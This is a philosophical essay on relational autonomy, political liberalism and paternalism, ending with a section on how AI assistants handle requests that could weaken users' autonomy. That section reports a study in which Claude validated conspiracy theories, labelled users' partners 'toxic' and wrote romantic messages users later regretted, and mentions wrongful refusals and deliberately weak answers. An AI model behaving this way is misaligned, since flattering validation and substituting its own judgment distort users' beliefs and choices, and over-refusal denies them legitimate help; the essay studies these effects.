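Christman made the charge in a 2004 article and in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). He defends political liberalism, which John Rawls developed for societies whose members disagree deeply about religion and morality. On this view, reasonable people must be able to accept a society's basic principles from within their different outlooks. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. The state should therefore not take sides between reasonable ideals of how to live, even if one of them is correct.

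Christman has two worries about accounts like Oshana's. They might allow the state to impose an ideal of equality on people who do not share it, and they might deny those people a voice. His argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Certain social relations, such as not being in another person's power, are part of what autonomy is, whether or not a person wants them.
2. If they are part of autonomy, they are good for people who do not value them.
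3. If they are good for people in this way, the state should promote them.
4. Only autonomous people count as full participants when a society settles its principles of justice.
5. The state wrongs people if it promotes an ideal that they reasonably reject, or if it denies them a full say because their lives do not fit that ideal.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the state should promote equal relations among people who reject them. Premises 1 and 4 imply that people who live in unequal relations do not have a full say. Premise 5 implies that both results are objectionable, so a political liberal should not accept the account.

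Christman warns, in a passage that Lee quotes, that autonomy-based principles of justice may "exclude from participation" anyone who rejects the relations that substantive accounts require. He thinks that calling someone non-autonomous implies that she lacks the standing of an independent citizen, whose outlook counts when a democracy makes policy.

Westlund avoids the argument by rejecting the version of premise 1 that troubles Christman, since a person can be answerable to others without living on equal terms with them. Oshana cannot give this reply.

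### Must the state promote what is good?

Premise 3 is the easiest to deny. Joseph Raz admits that saying something is objectively good and that nobody has a duty to promote it has a "paradoxical air", but he thinks there is no contradiction. Stoljar points out that political liberals themselves rely on the two claims being compatible, since they allow that some ideals may be sound but ask the state not to act on them. If Christman insisted that objective goods must guide policy, he would have to give up the restraint he wants the state to show. This reply seems decisive against the claim that Oshana's definition commits her to political perfectionism.

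Stoljar also thinks Oshana could avoid premise 2. Consider a young Black man in a city where the police stop and search people like him more or less at will. Even if no officer has ever stopped him, he is not secure against it, so on Oshana's account he lacks practical control over his daily life. This makes equality part of her definition. But she could state her view as a conditional that someone who doesn't care about autonomy could accept: if we care about autonomy, we must also care about some form of equality, because people have this kind of control only under such equality.

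This is logically correct, but if Oshana relies on it and does not claim that practical control is worth having, her account can only describe the young man's situation, not explain what is wrong with it. She would do better to accept premise 2 and reject premise 3.

Oshana answers Christman in the fifth chapter of her 2006 book. Her account lets her accept the label "perfectionist" in the sense that living under one's own control is good even for people who would rather not live that way. Every theorist who thinks that autonomy is valuable, and not just widely wanted, has to say something similar. This leaves open what a government may do to promote autonomy.

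### Who gets a full say?

Premise 4 is a bigger problem than Christman's warning suggests. He worries about people who reject equal relations, but on Oshana's account rejecting them does not make anyone less autonomous. Her released prisoner is autonomous although he longs to be back in his cell. An enslaved man who plots his escape every night is not autonomous, although he values independence more than almost anyone. If only autonomous people had a full say, the prisoner would have one and the enslaved man would not, even though the enslaved man has more to complain of. Christman is right that this would be intolerable, but the result depends on premise 4, which Oshana does not need.

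Catriona Mackenzie rejects it in a 2008 article, published in Spanish as *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo* (Mackenzie 2019). She distinguishes political from personal autonomy. Political autonomy consists of legal and political rights that people hold against the state, and it should require only minimal competence. Personal autonomy requires much more, and a person can have it to different degrees and in only some parts of her life. Mackenzie's example is a teacher who is sure of her authority at work but lets her husband make all the family's financial decisions. The teacher keeps her vote and her liberties regardless of how much personal autonomy she has.

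The distinction would not prevent every abuse. Mackenzie concedes that supposedly liberal societies have disempowered whole groups on the grounds that their members could not govern themselves, and officials could misuse her theory in the same way. But she argues that any fairly demanding theory carries this risk, including Christman's. She gives the example of Mrs H., who has lost a leg to bone cancer and whose husband has left her because he is ashamed of her condition. Mrs H. now thinks she has no reason to live. Christman would probably agree that she is not fully autonomous, because depression or years of intimidation may have distorted her reflection. So he too needs a way to keep this judgment from depriving her of her standing as a citizen.

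Mackenzie adds that demanding conditions can serve the opposite political purpose. A woman may have every legal right to decide for herself, but abusive relationships and institutions that exclude her may have kept her from developing the ability to use those rights. A theory that requires only minimal competence explains little about her situation, but a more demanding one can explain why she has a complaint against her society.

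Two other arguments suggest that whether people are autonomous should not decide whether they have a say. Holroyd argues in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions* that no account on which social relations are part of autonomy can identify whom we ought to protect from hard paternalism. If so, we need a less demanding concept for that purpose anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Stoljar's "The Perfectionist Challenge to Relational Theories of Justice" (2024) for the view that calling people non-autonomous does not in itself disrespect them. On that view, an official could say that the slave lacks autonomy and still treat his testimony as the most important evidence.

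### Raz and the objection from respect

Some philosophers accept that the state may promote autonomy and deny that this wrongs anyone. Raz, the best-known liberal among them, argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is an important part of a flourishing life, and so governments should provide the options it requires. He rejects what he calls the doctrine of restraint, on which the state must be neutral between valid and invalid ideals of the good, and he lets the state help acceptable ideals more than unacceptable ones. He remains a liberal partly because he thinks there are many objective goods, so people can flourish in very different ways.

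Raz combines a demanding account of autonomy with political perfectionism, but Stoljar denies that he derives his perfectionism from his account of autonomy. On her reading, he would still be a political perfectionist if autonomy were not an ideal at all. The fact that he holds both views therefore doesn't support premise 3.

Mackenzie, who defends a weak account, also accepts political perfectionism. She thinks people can regard themselves as entitled to run their own lives only if others recognise them as having that authority. She concludes that a just society must arrange its legal, political and economic institutions to provide this recognition. She denies that this commits her to the view that there is a single best kind of life.

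Martha Nussbaum has given an influential argument against policies like these. She agrees that we respect persons, not their doctrines. But some commitments are central to people's identities, and she infers that respecting people requires letting them pursue those commitments, unless doing so violates others' rights or the state has some other compelling interest. On her view, a state that prefers one reasonable way of life to another therefore fails to respect the citizens who live the other way.

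Stoljar replies that respect depends on how the state reaches its decisions, not on what it decides. A workplace committee cannot adopt every member's opinion, and a judge cannot be neutral between the parties to a lawsuit. Both show respect by treating people as able to explain themselves, letting them make their case and answer their opponents, and giving reasons for the decision. She also cites psychological evidence that people feel respected when they have had a fair hearing, though she admits that feeling respected is not the same as being respected.

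This is plausible for a committee choosing office furniture, but much less so for a government that hears a religious minority for a month, answers each of its arguments politely, and then forbids it to worship. The minority could reasonably say that the hearing did not make up for the ban. A fair process seems necessary for respect but not always sufficient, and how much more is needed depends on what the state intends to do. A small museum subsidy that a believer dislikes probably requires no more than a fair hearing.

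Stoljar also gives the example of a white supremacist whose racism may be as central to his identity as another man's faith. If hindering a view that is central to someone's identity always disrespects him, then political liberals let the state disrespect the racist when they allow it to prevent racist laws. That would be awkward for them, because he is owed respect as a person too. But Nussbaum's principle makes an exception for people who violate the rights of others, so she can say that the state respects the racist and stops him only to protect his victims. A woman who freely accepts a subordinate place in her own marriage need not violate anyone's rights, so the racist's case does not show that the state may discourage her way of life.

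Political liberalism has drawbacks too. Stoljar reports Steven Wall's point that it may forbid the state to act on the correct conception of justice if reasonable people could reject that conception. This problem grows as more views count as reasonable, and Nussbaum counts even a belief in astrology. Premise 5 is therefore defensible as a rule against bans and heavy penalties, but doubtful as a rule against every kind of official encouragement.

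### Strong, weak and socio-relational accounts

Christman aims his argument mainly at socio-relational accounts, but strong accounts seem more vulnerable to it. On a strong account, some people lack autonomy because of what they value, so a state that wanted to increase their autonomy would have to change their convictions. Susan Babbitt goes furthest, since she builds premise 2 into her definition of autonomy by appealing to objective interests. Anita Superson appeals only to a person's equal worth, which is closer to what a liberal state already assumes about its citizens. But even this can conflict with religious convictions, since a woman may believe that she is her husband's equal as a voter but his inferior in the eyes of God.

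Weak accounts give the state less reason to interfere with anyone's convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fabian Freyenhagen argues that a weakly substantive view is compatible with political liberalism as long as reasonable people could accept its values as part of an overlapping consensus. Sigurdur Kristinsson had already argued for a weakly substantive account in *The Limits of Neutrality* (2000). A defence like Freyenhagen's accepts premise 5 but denies that it applies, on the grounds that nobody could reasonably reject these values.

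How controversial a weak substantive account is depends on which attitudes it requires. Paul Benson's later view requires a person to think that she is entitled to speak for herself. A religious believer who prizes humility could think this, since she may expect to answer to God for her own conduct and not for her husband's. But accounts of self-respect that require people to believe in their moral equality at home as well as in politics are nearly as controversial as strong accounts.

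Socio-relational accounts are in a better position than Christman's argument suggests. Oshana takes from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit the idea that autonomous people are free from domination, meaning the possibility of arbitrary interference. Lovett and Whitfield note that many republicans agree with political liberals that the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good. A state can consistently oppose domination and remain neutral, because it can protect a woman against her husband's power without taking a view about whether she should obey him. If she has money and a safe place to go, and still chooses to do as he says, she keeps the kind of control that matters most on Oshana's account.

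The case is different if the state also discourages her from obeying him. Oshana's other conditions give the state some reason to do this, because they include judgments about what families may reasonably expect of their members. A policy based on those judgments would take sides in disputes that many religions have views about.

### Do procedural accounts escape?

Christman presents his account as a better basis for liberal politics because it places no limit on what people may value. Suzy Killmister (2013) does not deny any particular premise of his objection to Oshana, but argues that if it succeeds, it defeats his own account too. As Stoljar reports, Killmister thinks it "highly contentious" to assume that citizens with different outlooks would all accept even a content-neutral conception of autonomy.

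A man whose church regards critical reflection on its teaching as a form of pride might object to Christman's conditions. The conditions forbid no particular belief, but Christman values a capacity to question that the man considers a temptation. Christman can reply that his test is hypothetical, so the man need not use this capacity. That makes the condition easier to meet, but under it a faith that could survive reflection still ranks above one that could not.

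Stoljar's more specific criticism concerns Christman's requirement that people have some education and exposure to alternatives. She argues that in a patriarchal society, most girls will never be able to question the roles they grow up with unless they receive the same education as boys. She concludes that Christman must assume equal schooling is morally required, whatever the girls or their parents want. If reasonable people disagree about equal schooling, then under political liberalism the state should not insist on it, and so fails to protect the autonomy that liberals care about.

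But Stoljar defended Oshana by saying that a theorist can identify what autonomy requires without claiming that anyone ought to provide it. Christman can use the same defence. He can say that girls need a decent education *if* they are to be autonomous, without saying that anyone ought to give them one. So either both theories avoid perfectionism in this way, or both are committed to some objective goods once Oshana and Christman add that autonomy matters.

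Christman also has an argument for education that does not depend on how good autonomous lives are. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he explains that an overlapping consensus is legitimate only if citizens can competently endorse or reject the principles they live under. Girls who have never learned that they could disagree cannot give this kind of consent. The state can therefore teach them to think for themselves because democracy needs such citizens, without telling their parents that a reflective life is better than an obedient one. The parents may see little difference in practice, because their daughters will attend the same lessons under either justification.

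Some liberals accept a limited perfectionism for similar reasons. Ben Colburn understands autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he thinks a state committed to it should not promote other ideals. Such a state still promotes one good but leaves people to choose among many ways of life. It would have the most difficulty with people who do not want to decide for themselves.

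Procedural accounts therefore also contain values, but ones that more people could accept. Very few people object in principle to being able to think about their own lives, whereas many more object to the claim that wives should not obey their husbands. This gives procedural accounts an advantage for someone who wants a theory of justice that most citizens could accept.

### A nursing home and its funding

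Suppose a religious community of two hundred people runs a nursing home. The community's members own everything in common. The elders, who are all men, decide who works where and who may go to college. Anyone who leaves gets nothing. The state pays every nursing home a fixed amount per resident, but a new government minister proposes to pay this one only if the community makes its members more independent by giving every adult a share of the common property that she can take if she leaves.

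The minister has apparently accepted premise 1, since he treats the power to leave as part of autonomy. Oshana would agree that a woman who can leave only by becoming destitute has little control over her life. If he adds that the members would be better off with their own property, although many of them joined to give it up, he has accepted premise 2. And if he thinks this is reason enough to withhold the money, he has accepted premise 3.

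He could defend the same rule without premises 2 and 3. Political liberals think that people must be free to change their religion, and a woman is not very free to change hers if she would then have to sleep in a bus station. On this argument, the minister only wants to make sure that the people who stay do so willingly, and he takes no view about whether common ownership is a good way to live.

This defence would cover little more than the right to leave. If the minister also required the community to pay its members individual wages and elect women as elders, he would be changing the community for people who don't want to leave. If he demanded that its preachers stop telling wives to obey, he would be acting on the kind of judgment that strong accounts make about values. A procedural theorist might instead ask what the community's school teaches, and whether its children ever hear about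 other ways of life. Each of these rules would promote autonomy on somebody's account, but the community could reasonably object to some much more than others.

The type of funding matters too. If the community wanted a special grant to celebrate its history, the minister could refuse without doing it much harm. But he pays every other nursing home for the same work, and the residents here are just as well looked after. Withholding the money penalises the members for how they live, so premise 5 counts strongly against any condition that does more than protect people who want to leave.

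Premise 4 becomes relevant if the minister invites comments and forty women write to say that they like things as they are. He might set their letters aside, reasoning that women in their position cannot speak for themselves. This would be the exclusion that Christman feared. Lee mentions a similar real case, the French controversy over the hijab discussed by Cécile Laborde, in which people perceived veiled Muslim women as lacking agency in their choices. If the minister has good reason to suspect that the elders dictated the letters, he should arrange to talk to the women without the elders present, because he still needs to know what the women think.

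## Does calling a choice non-autonomous show disrespect or permit interference?

A minister who ignores the women's letters disrespects them by his conduct, and Marilyn Friedman worries that a theory of autonomy can encourage people to behave like him. In *Autonomy, Gender, Politics* (2003), she argues that if a content-neutral account and a substantive one are about equally convincing, we should prefer the content-neutral one because it will lead us to respect more people. She thinks a more demanding account would lead people to see more of those around them as "failures at personhood".

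Friedman adds that Western cultures have long associated autonomy with a select few, typically successful white men. She counters Natalie Stoljar's feminist intuition with another, that women in traditional roles can live by values worth caring about without being slavish. Friedman's tie-breaker applies only if the accounts are equally convincing, so it will not persuade Stoljar, who doesn't think they are.

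### Whom would the verdict disrespect?

Daventry (2020) argues in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* that no version of the objection from respect succeeds. It may be disrespectful to deny that someone is autonomous when she is, but the theorists disagree about whether the Deferential Wife is autonomous. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to identify, before we know what autonomy is, the people we would disrespect by calling them non-autonomous.

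Daventry finds three groups in the literature who might be disrespected when a choice is called non-autonomous: people who believe they run their own lives, people who can reflect and act on their reflections, and people whose oppression explains the verdict. Even if a woman belongs to all three groups, Daventry sees no disrespect in calling her choice non-autonomous. Similarly, a writer who argues that eating meat is wrong denies some of her readers a good opinion they think they deserve, but she doesn't disrespect them.

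Uma Narayan objects to what she calls the "engulfing view", on which women under patriarchy can only acquiesce like zombies. Daventry agrees that overlooking these women's skills would be disrespectful. But autonomy comes in degrees, so a theorist can say both that the Deferential Wife reasons well about how to reach her goals and that she is not fully autonomous because her upbringing damaged her sense of worth.

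Diana Meyers objects instead that demanding accounts burden the victims of oppression, who must find their own ways around unjust institutions if they don't want theorists to downgrade their autonomy. Daventry answers that those who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as strong a duty to restore the victims' autonomy. If the victims have a duty too, that may be unfair, but she follows Carol Hay in thinking that we should admit this and count it among the harms of oppression. Daventry thinks it would be patronizing to pretend, just to be nice, that an oppressed woman has all the control over her life she could want.

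These replies show that a philosopher can call a choice non-autonomous without disrespecting anyone. They are a weaker answer to Friedman's prediction about how other people will use that judgment, because people may draw a bad inference even after someone has explained why it is bad. Khader gives some evidence that they do. An edited collection on autonomy reports that some people conclude from relational accounts that when women make "illiberal" choices for lack of opportunity, "their choices are not to be respected". Narayan says that supporters of coercive policies against practices such as veiling often argue this way. This evidence shows that some people draw the inference, but not that they would respect women more if philosophers defined autonomy differently.

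Daventry's comparison with the meat-eater also leaves out that a woman whom officials judge to be non-autonomous may lose the right to decide, whereas the meat-eater can disagree with the writer and keep eating meat.

### From "not autonomous" to "may be overridden"

Paternalism is interfering with a person for her own good, against her will or without consulting it. It is soft if her choice is not autonomous and hard if it is. Most people accept some soft paternalism, such as taking the car keys from a friend who is drunk, and are much warier of hard paternalism. The more conditions an account places on autonomy, the more cases of hard paternalism it turns into soft ones, though nothing about the people has changed. The worry can be stated as an argument:

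1. A choice is protected from paternalism only if it is autonomous.
2. On substantive accounts, some choices that meet every procedural condition are still not autonomous.
3. Substantive accounts therefore leave some choices unprotected that procedural accounts protect, and adding further conditions can only shrink the protected group.

The argument is valid, and a substantive theorist cannot reject premise 2. But she can reject premise 1 by denying that only autonomy protects a choice from interference, and still hold that nobody may override an autonomous choice for the person's own good. Similarly, homeowners may keep visitors out because they own the house, but tenants, who don't own it, may also do so.

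John Christman accepts something like premise 1, because he wants autonomy to set the limits of paternalistic interference. Daventry thinks it is unfair to assume that Oshana and Stoljar want this too. She distinguishes having the authority to govern oneself from actually governing oneself, and argues that having the authority plausibly requires less. If Suzy Killmister is right, it requires only the capacity to govern oneself. For example, a teenager who has just come of age has authority over his money before he has shown that he can manage it.

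Even someone who accepts premise 1 needs more than the verdict that a choice is non-autonomous to justify interfering with it. Suppose a relative could force the Deferential Wife to leave her marriage. If she would then be homeless and miserable, he should leave her alone, whether or not her choice to stay is autonomous.

Rejecting premise 1 does not remove every threat of interference, because someone who thinks autonomy is a good to be promoted may want to interfere to produce more of it. Khader quotes Oshana's remark that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve autonomy that a competent person's own conduct threatens. Oshana would override the person's present choice to protect their later autonomy, much as Gerald Dworkin defends laws requiring seat belts, and she does not claim here that the present choice lacks autonomy. Procedural theorists can be tempted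 by this reasoning too, unless they distinguish respecting autonomy from maximising it.

### Lydia's hair

Khader herself objects to accounts like Oshana's, which require better social conditions than oppressed people have. She asks what someone who accepts these accounts would recommend in an unjust society, treating autonomy first as an ideal of character.

Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes, keeps a certain figure and rarely asserts herself directly. This makes colleagues and clients more likely to think her competent and less likely to find her hostile. If she stopped, she would probably get worse cases and fewer promotions, but carrying on may reinforce the expectation that women like her should do all this. Khader thinks oppressed people often have to choose in this way between their own well-being and opposing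 their group's subordination.

If autonomy requires taking up the opportunities that already lead to success in one's own society, Lydia would show a feminist virtue by straightening her hair, which seems perverse. If it instead requires living as an equal, as Khader interprets Oshana, Lydia should act as if her colleagues already treated her as an equal. She would suffer for doing so and would probably not change the norm, since that usually takes collective action.

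The second half of this dilemma depends on reading Oshana's account as advice. But someone can say that Lydia would control more of her life if nobody penalised her for her hair, without telling her to behave as if nobody did. Similarly, a doctor can think that health includes being able to walk without telling a patient with a broken leg to get up. Khader anticipates this kind of reply, and says that an account which only describes the conditions people should have gives them no guidance, and so cannot serve as an ideal of character. Oshana can accept that, and readers who want such an ideal could turn to the skills Meyers describes.

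### Who becomes open to interference?

Khader's objection is more serious when these accounts are used to set limits on paternalism. If people have authority over their lives because they are autonomous, and oppression by definition makes people less autonomous, then oppressed people have less authority over their lives than their oppressors have over their own. A procedural theorist may also find that an oppressive upbringing has left some people without the skills of reflection, but she has to examine those people to find out, because it doesn't follow from her definition of autonomy.

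Khader adds that the usual objection to coercion, that it violates people's autonomy, can no longer be made on behalf of the oppressed. Coercion may even seem to give them autonomy. Clare Chambers supports a ban on breast implants, and Khader grants that a ban might be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts, since no woman can end that expectation alone.

The remaining problem is that people may overlook the losses such a policy causes. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy her beauty routine. A ban might give women of colour more options in the long run, but it would take away something she cares about. If opportunities and self-government are two parts of one good, people may easily think that a gain in opportunities makes up for her loss of self-government.

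In her essay for *The Philosopher*, Khader describes policymakers who try to prevent early marriage by raising girls' educational aspirations, though the girls say they marry because of poor economic prospects. Making a girl stay at school might keep her in a violent classroom and deprive her of her only realistic way out of poverty. Elizabeth Sperry also doubts that outsiders can judge such choices well, but Khader is more concerned with who suffers when they judge badly.

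Holroyd reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that applies to any account on which a person must stand in certain relations to others to be autonomous. Christman's objection covers only relations with values built into them. Suppose an account required autonomous people to have somebody to talk to. A competent hermit would not be autonomous, so he would have no protection from neighbours who wanted to move him into town for his own good. Yet whether he has somebody to talk to seems to be the wrong kind of fact to settle whether they may move him.

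Oshana's account gives a worse result if we combine it with premise 1. Together they imply that when a husband takes control of his wife's life, she loses her autonomy, so the main objection to her brother taking control next no longer applies. Holroyd concludes that we should reject accounts like Oshana's and keep using autonomy to limit paternalism. Someone who finds those accounts illuminating could instead keep them and stop using autonomy for that purpose.

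Humphries (2025) replies in *Defending Relational Autonomy* that such accounts necessarily oppose the relations of power that paternalism requires. This is a good answer to the case of the brother, because the wife would be in his power as she had been in her husband's, and no more autonomous than before. It is weaker against the ban on implants, which does not put any particular woman under somebody's ongoing control.

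### Low thresholds

Narayan proposes that a normal adult chooses autonomously if nobody is coercing her, however unjustly limited her options are. This minimal standard protects almost everyone, but "normal" and "coercing" must be applied carefully. The doctors who diagnosed the physician's wife with hysteria would not have called her normal. The Taliban coerced women into wearing the burqa, but that didn't give foreign charities the right to decide where those women should live. The standard works best if we apply it to one decision at a time and don't assume that somebody else may decide for a person who falls short of it.

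Friedman's threshold is also low, but she allows for degrees of autonomy above it. A wife who endorses her subservience can meet the threshold, and meeting it is enough for protection, however far above it other women are. Similarly, someone who barely passed her driving test may use the same roads as an expert. The difference in degree can still help explain what the wife lost because of her upbringing.

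Friedman's threshold also excludes some people. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Autonomy, Gender, and Politics*, content-neutral accounts require that a person has subjected her motives to "appropriate critical scrutiny". Many people have never scrutinised their reasons for marrying or for going to church. If an account is always better for respecting more people, Friedman should prefer one that requires less scrutiny than hers. Presumably she would reply that an account that requires too little is not a plausible account of self-government, but substantive theorists make the same objection to hers.

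A substantive theorist could borrow Friedman's structure by keeping the threshold for autonomy procedural and holding that self-respect or social power makes people above that threshold more autonomous. She could then claim only that these are necessary for full autonomy, not for being autonomous at all.

### One concept for protection and another for diagnosis

The alternative is to use two concepts. As Daventry reports, Narayan herself finds it plausible that we need both a "thin" conception of autonomy and a "thick" one, for different purposes. Oshana's distinction between political and personal autonomy has the same effect. We would use the thin concept to determine whose decisions to leave alone, and the thick one to help describe what oppression does to people.

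Khader suspects that this is ad hoc. Defenders of demanding accounts have said that people are protected from coercion by their rationality, by their negative freedom, or by the principle that we may restrict people only to prevent harm. But liberals usually care about noninterference because it lets people live autonomously, so these answers seem to depend on autonomy after all. Khader also asks what we gain by calling opportunities "autonomy" when we already have the word "opportunity". She imagines a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class, but who ends up taking it because she mistook the room number. The girl gains an opportunity, but it would be odd to say that she exercised her autonomy by going to the wrong room.

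One recent theory of paternalism would make the separation less ad hoc. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, just as they do with their bodies or property. On this view, someone who tries to benefit a person without adequately consulting her will is like a trespasser. If Parry is right, protection depends on competence, so a woman does not forfeit this right by believing that wives should obey, or by marrying a man who controls the money, any more than she forfeits the right to her own body.

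*Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) uses a similar idea to explain what is wrong with policies such as benevolently sexist ones. Such policies are disrespectful because they selectively neglect or deny some people's power over their own good, even if those people benefit. This fits Khader's complaint about unequal authority. An official who overrides only oppressed people's choices wrongs those people, and we can say so without claiming that oppression has left their autonomy intact.

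Khader's other worry is harder to answer. Many people who hear that a woman is not autonomous will take it to mean that she cannot think for herself, however carefully philosophers separate the two concepts. That is a reason to say instead that her husband controls her money, or that she gives her own interests too little weight, whichever is true.

### A patient who refuses because her husband objects

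Suppose Ruth has an early cancer that surgeons can usually cure. She can explain what the operation involves and what will probably happen without it. She would like to have the operation, but her husband, Daniel, is against it. She refuses it because she thinks a wife should let her husband decide such things.

By Stoljar's standard, Ruth's refusal is not autonomous, because it rests on an oppressive norm. Friedman could count it as autonomous if obeying Daniel is among Ruth's deepest commitments. Oshana would ask what Daniel could do to Ruth if she disobeyed. The surgeon does not have to settle this before she decides whether to operate. Ruth understands the decision and has made it, and a false belief about marriage does not entitle anyone to operate on a competent adult against her will. Stoljar can agree with this and still hold that the refusal is not autonomous.

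The verdict can still affect what else the surgeon does. She might ask to see Ruth alone, find out what Ruth would want if Daniel didn't mind, and book another appointment in case Ruth reconsiders. Ruth may find the questions unwelcome, but they leave the decision with her.

Now suppose Ruth reveals that Daniel has threatened to throw her out. Her refusal is no longer autonomous even by Narayan's standard, but the surgeon should not operate while Ruth still refuses. She should help Ruth find somewhere safe to stay and then ask her again. Anyone who stops Daniel from carrying out his threat is interfering with him to protect Ruth, so this is not paternalism towards him, and it doesn't override any choice of hers. The surgeon would have reason to decide for Ruth if Ruth were delirious and could not understand the question, but procedural accounts give that result too.

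Doubts about Ruth's autonomy would matter more if she were asking for an operation. Suppose she wants risky cosmetic surgery only because Daniel likes the idea. The surgeon needs valid consent before operating, and Garnett's example of a deferential wife who asks for euthanasia shows why a request like Ruth's might not provide it. If the surgeon declines, Ruth's body stays as it was, and she can ask someone else. So a doubt that could never justify forcing the cancer operation on Ruth might be reason enough to decline to perform the cosmetic one.

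## How do AI systems now handle requests that could weaken the user's own autonomy?

If Ruth's surgeon doubts that a decision is Ruth's own, the surgeon can ask to see Ruth without Daniel. But an AI assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT usually knows only what the user has typed. People still ask these systems whether their partners love them, what to text an ex, and whether to shower or eat first. The answers depend partly on rules that the developers write and train the systems to follow.

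### What the developers' rules look at

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as a detailed account of what Claude is, how it should behave and what values it should have. During training, Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own responses. *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, credits several Claude models with contributing to the text.

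Anthropic's announcement post, *Claude's new constitution*, explains why the document relies mostly on broad principles. A model that follows specific rules mechanically may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic keeps absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for some high-stakes behaviours. Hard constraints depend on what Claude would be doing, not on the user's reasons or state of mind. No hard constraint covers a wife's request for help planning her week around her husband's wishes, so Claude has to use judgment.

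*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes another rule, on how Claude should decline. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not helping. It does not have to give its reasons, but it should be a "transparent conscientious objector". If Claude would rather not write the wife's apology for a late dinner, it may decline without explaining, but it may not give her a deliberately weak one and imply that this is its best work. The rule applies whether Claude's doubts concern the content of the request, the user's state or harm to somebody else.

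OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, cite an example from its May 2024 release, in which a shopkeeper asks about popular shoplifting methods in order to spot them. The request mentions a crime but harms nobody, and a model that went by the wording alone would wrongly refuse it.

Some rules depend on the user's mental state. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a California law, SB 243, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines.

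### Measuring disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest body of evidence on these requests comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four researchers gave Anthropic as their affiliation. In the paper, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit her values.

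In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her wrongly that the land is only scrub. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

Unlike strong substantive accounts, this definition puts no limit on what a person may value. It also differs from Oshana's account, because under this definition a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. It is closest to a procedural account, though it requires accurate beliefs, which Christman's account does not. Deference alone does not count as disempowerment, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments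 for the user's may disempower her, even if its intentions are good.

A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, then looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret.

| What may be distorted | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs of actual distortion |
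|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

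The last column covers conversations with moderate as well as severe potential.

Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a rating of "moderate" passes even if the human chose "severe". The researchers also warn against reading the rates as precise.

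The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

### Verdicts, scripts and regrets

In conversations with potential for value distortion, users usually asked for a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude most often responded by judging somebody's character, for example by calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely pushed back.

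When the potential distortion concerned users' actions, Claude typically wrote a complete script. One group of users had it write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude included emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. The users apparently sent the messages with few or no changes and returned immediately for the next one.

In about 50 instances, users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is good evidence that they did not identify with what they had sent. But people also regret messages they write themselves, and the study does not compare the two, so we can't tell how much of the regret the AI caused.

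In another group of about 50 instances, users adopted conspiracy theories or similar ideas that Claude had validated, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. These users seldom expressed regret, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

The same thing could happen with value judgments, which makes it hard to interpret the finding that none had been distorted. The method could detect such a case only if the user recognised, within the same conversation, that a judgment was not really hers. It would miss a woman who had absorbed Claude's opinion of her husband and was content with it. Procedural tests that look for alienation have the same limitation, since they count the Deferential Wife as autonomous because she feels no alienation.

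### Users who treat the system as an authority

Sharma and colleagues also recorded "authority projection". In its severe form, users treat the AI as a sovereign or divine authority and explicitly submit to it. Some users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions, and said it knew better than they did. This was much rarer than severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about one conversation in 300.

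In 539 conversations examined for authority projection, users most often cast the AI as an expert or mentor. The next largest category consisted of users who made the AI call *them* master, which the classifier had included by mistake. The sample also contained role play and joking comments in computer code, so not everyone in it had surrendered their judgment.

Authority projection and emotional attachment were most strongly associated with signs of actual distortion. The researchers also tracked dependence, partly because it can indicate that someone trusts their own judgment less, which some weak accounts treat as a loss of autonomy. The associations are only correlational. Seeing the AI as an authority may lead people to follow bad advice, but people whose lives are already going badly may also be more likely to look for an authority.

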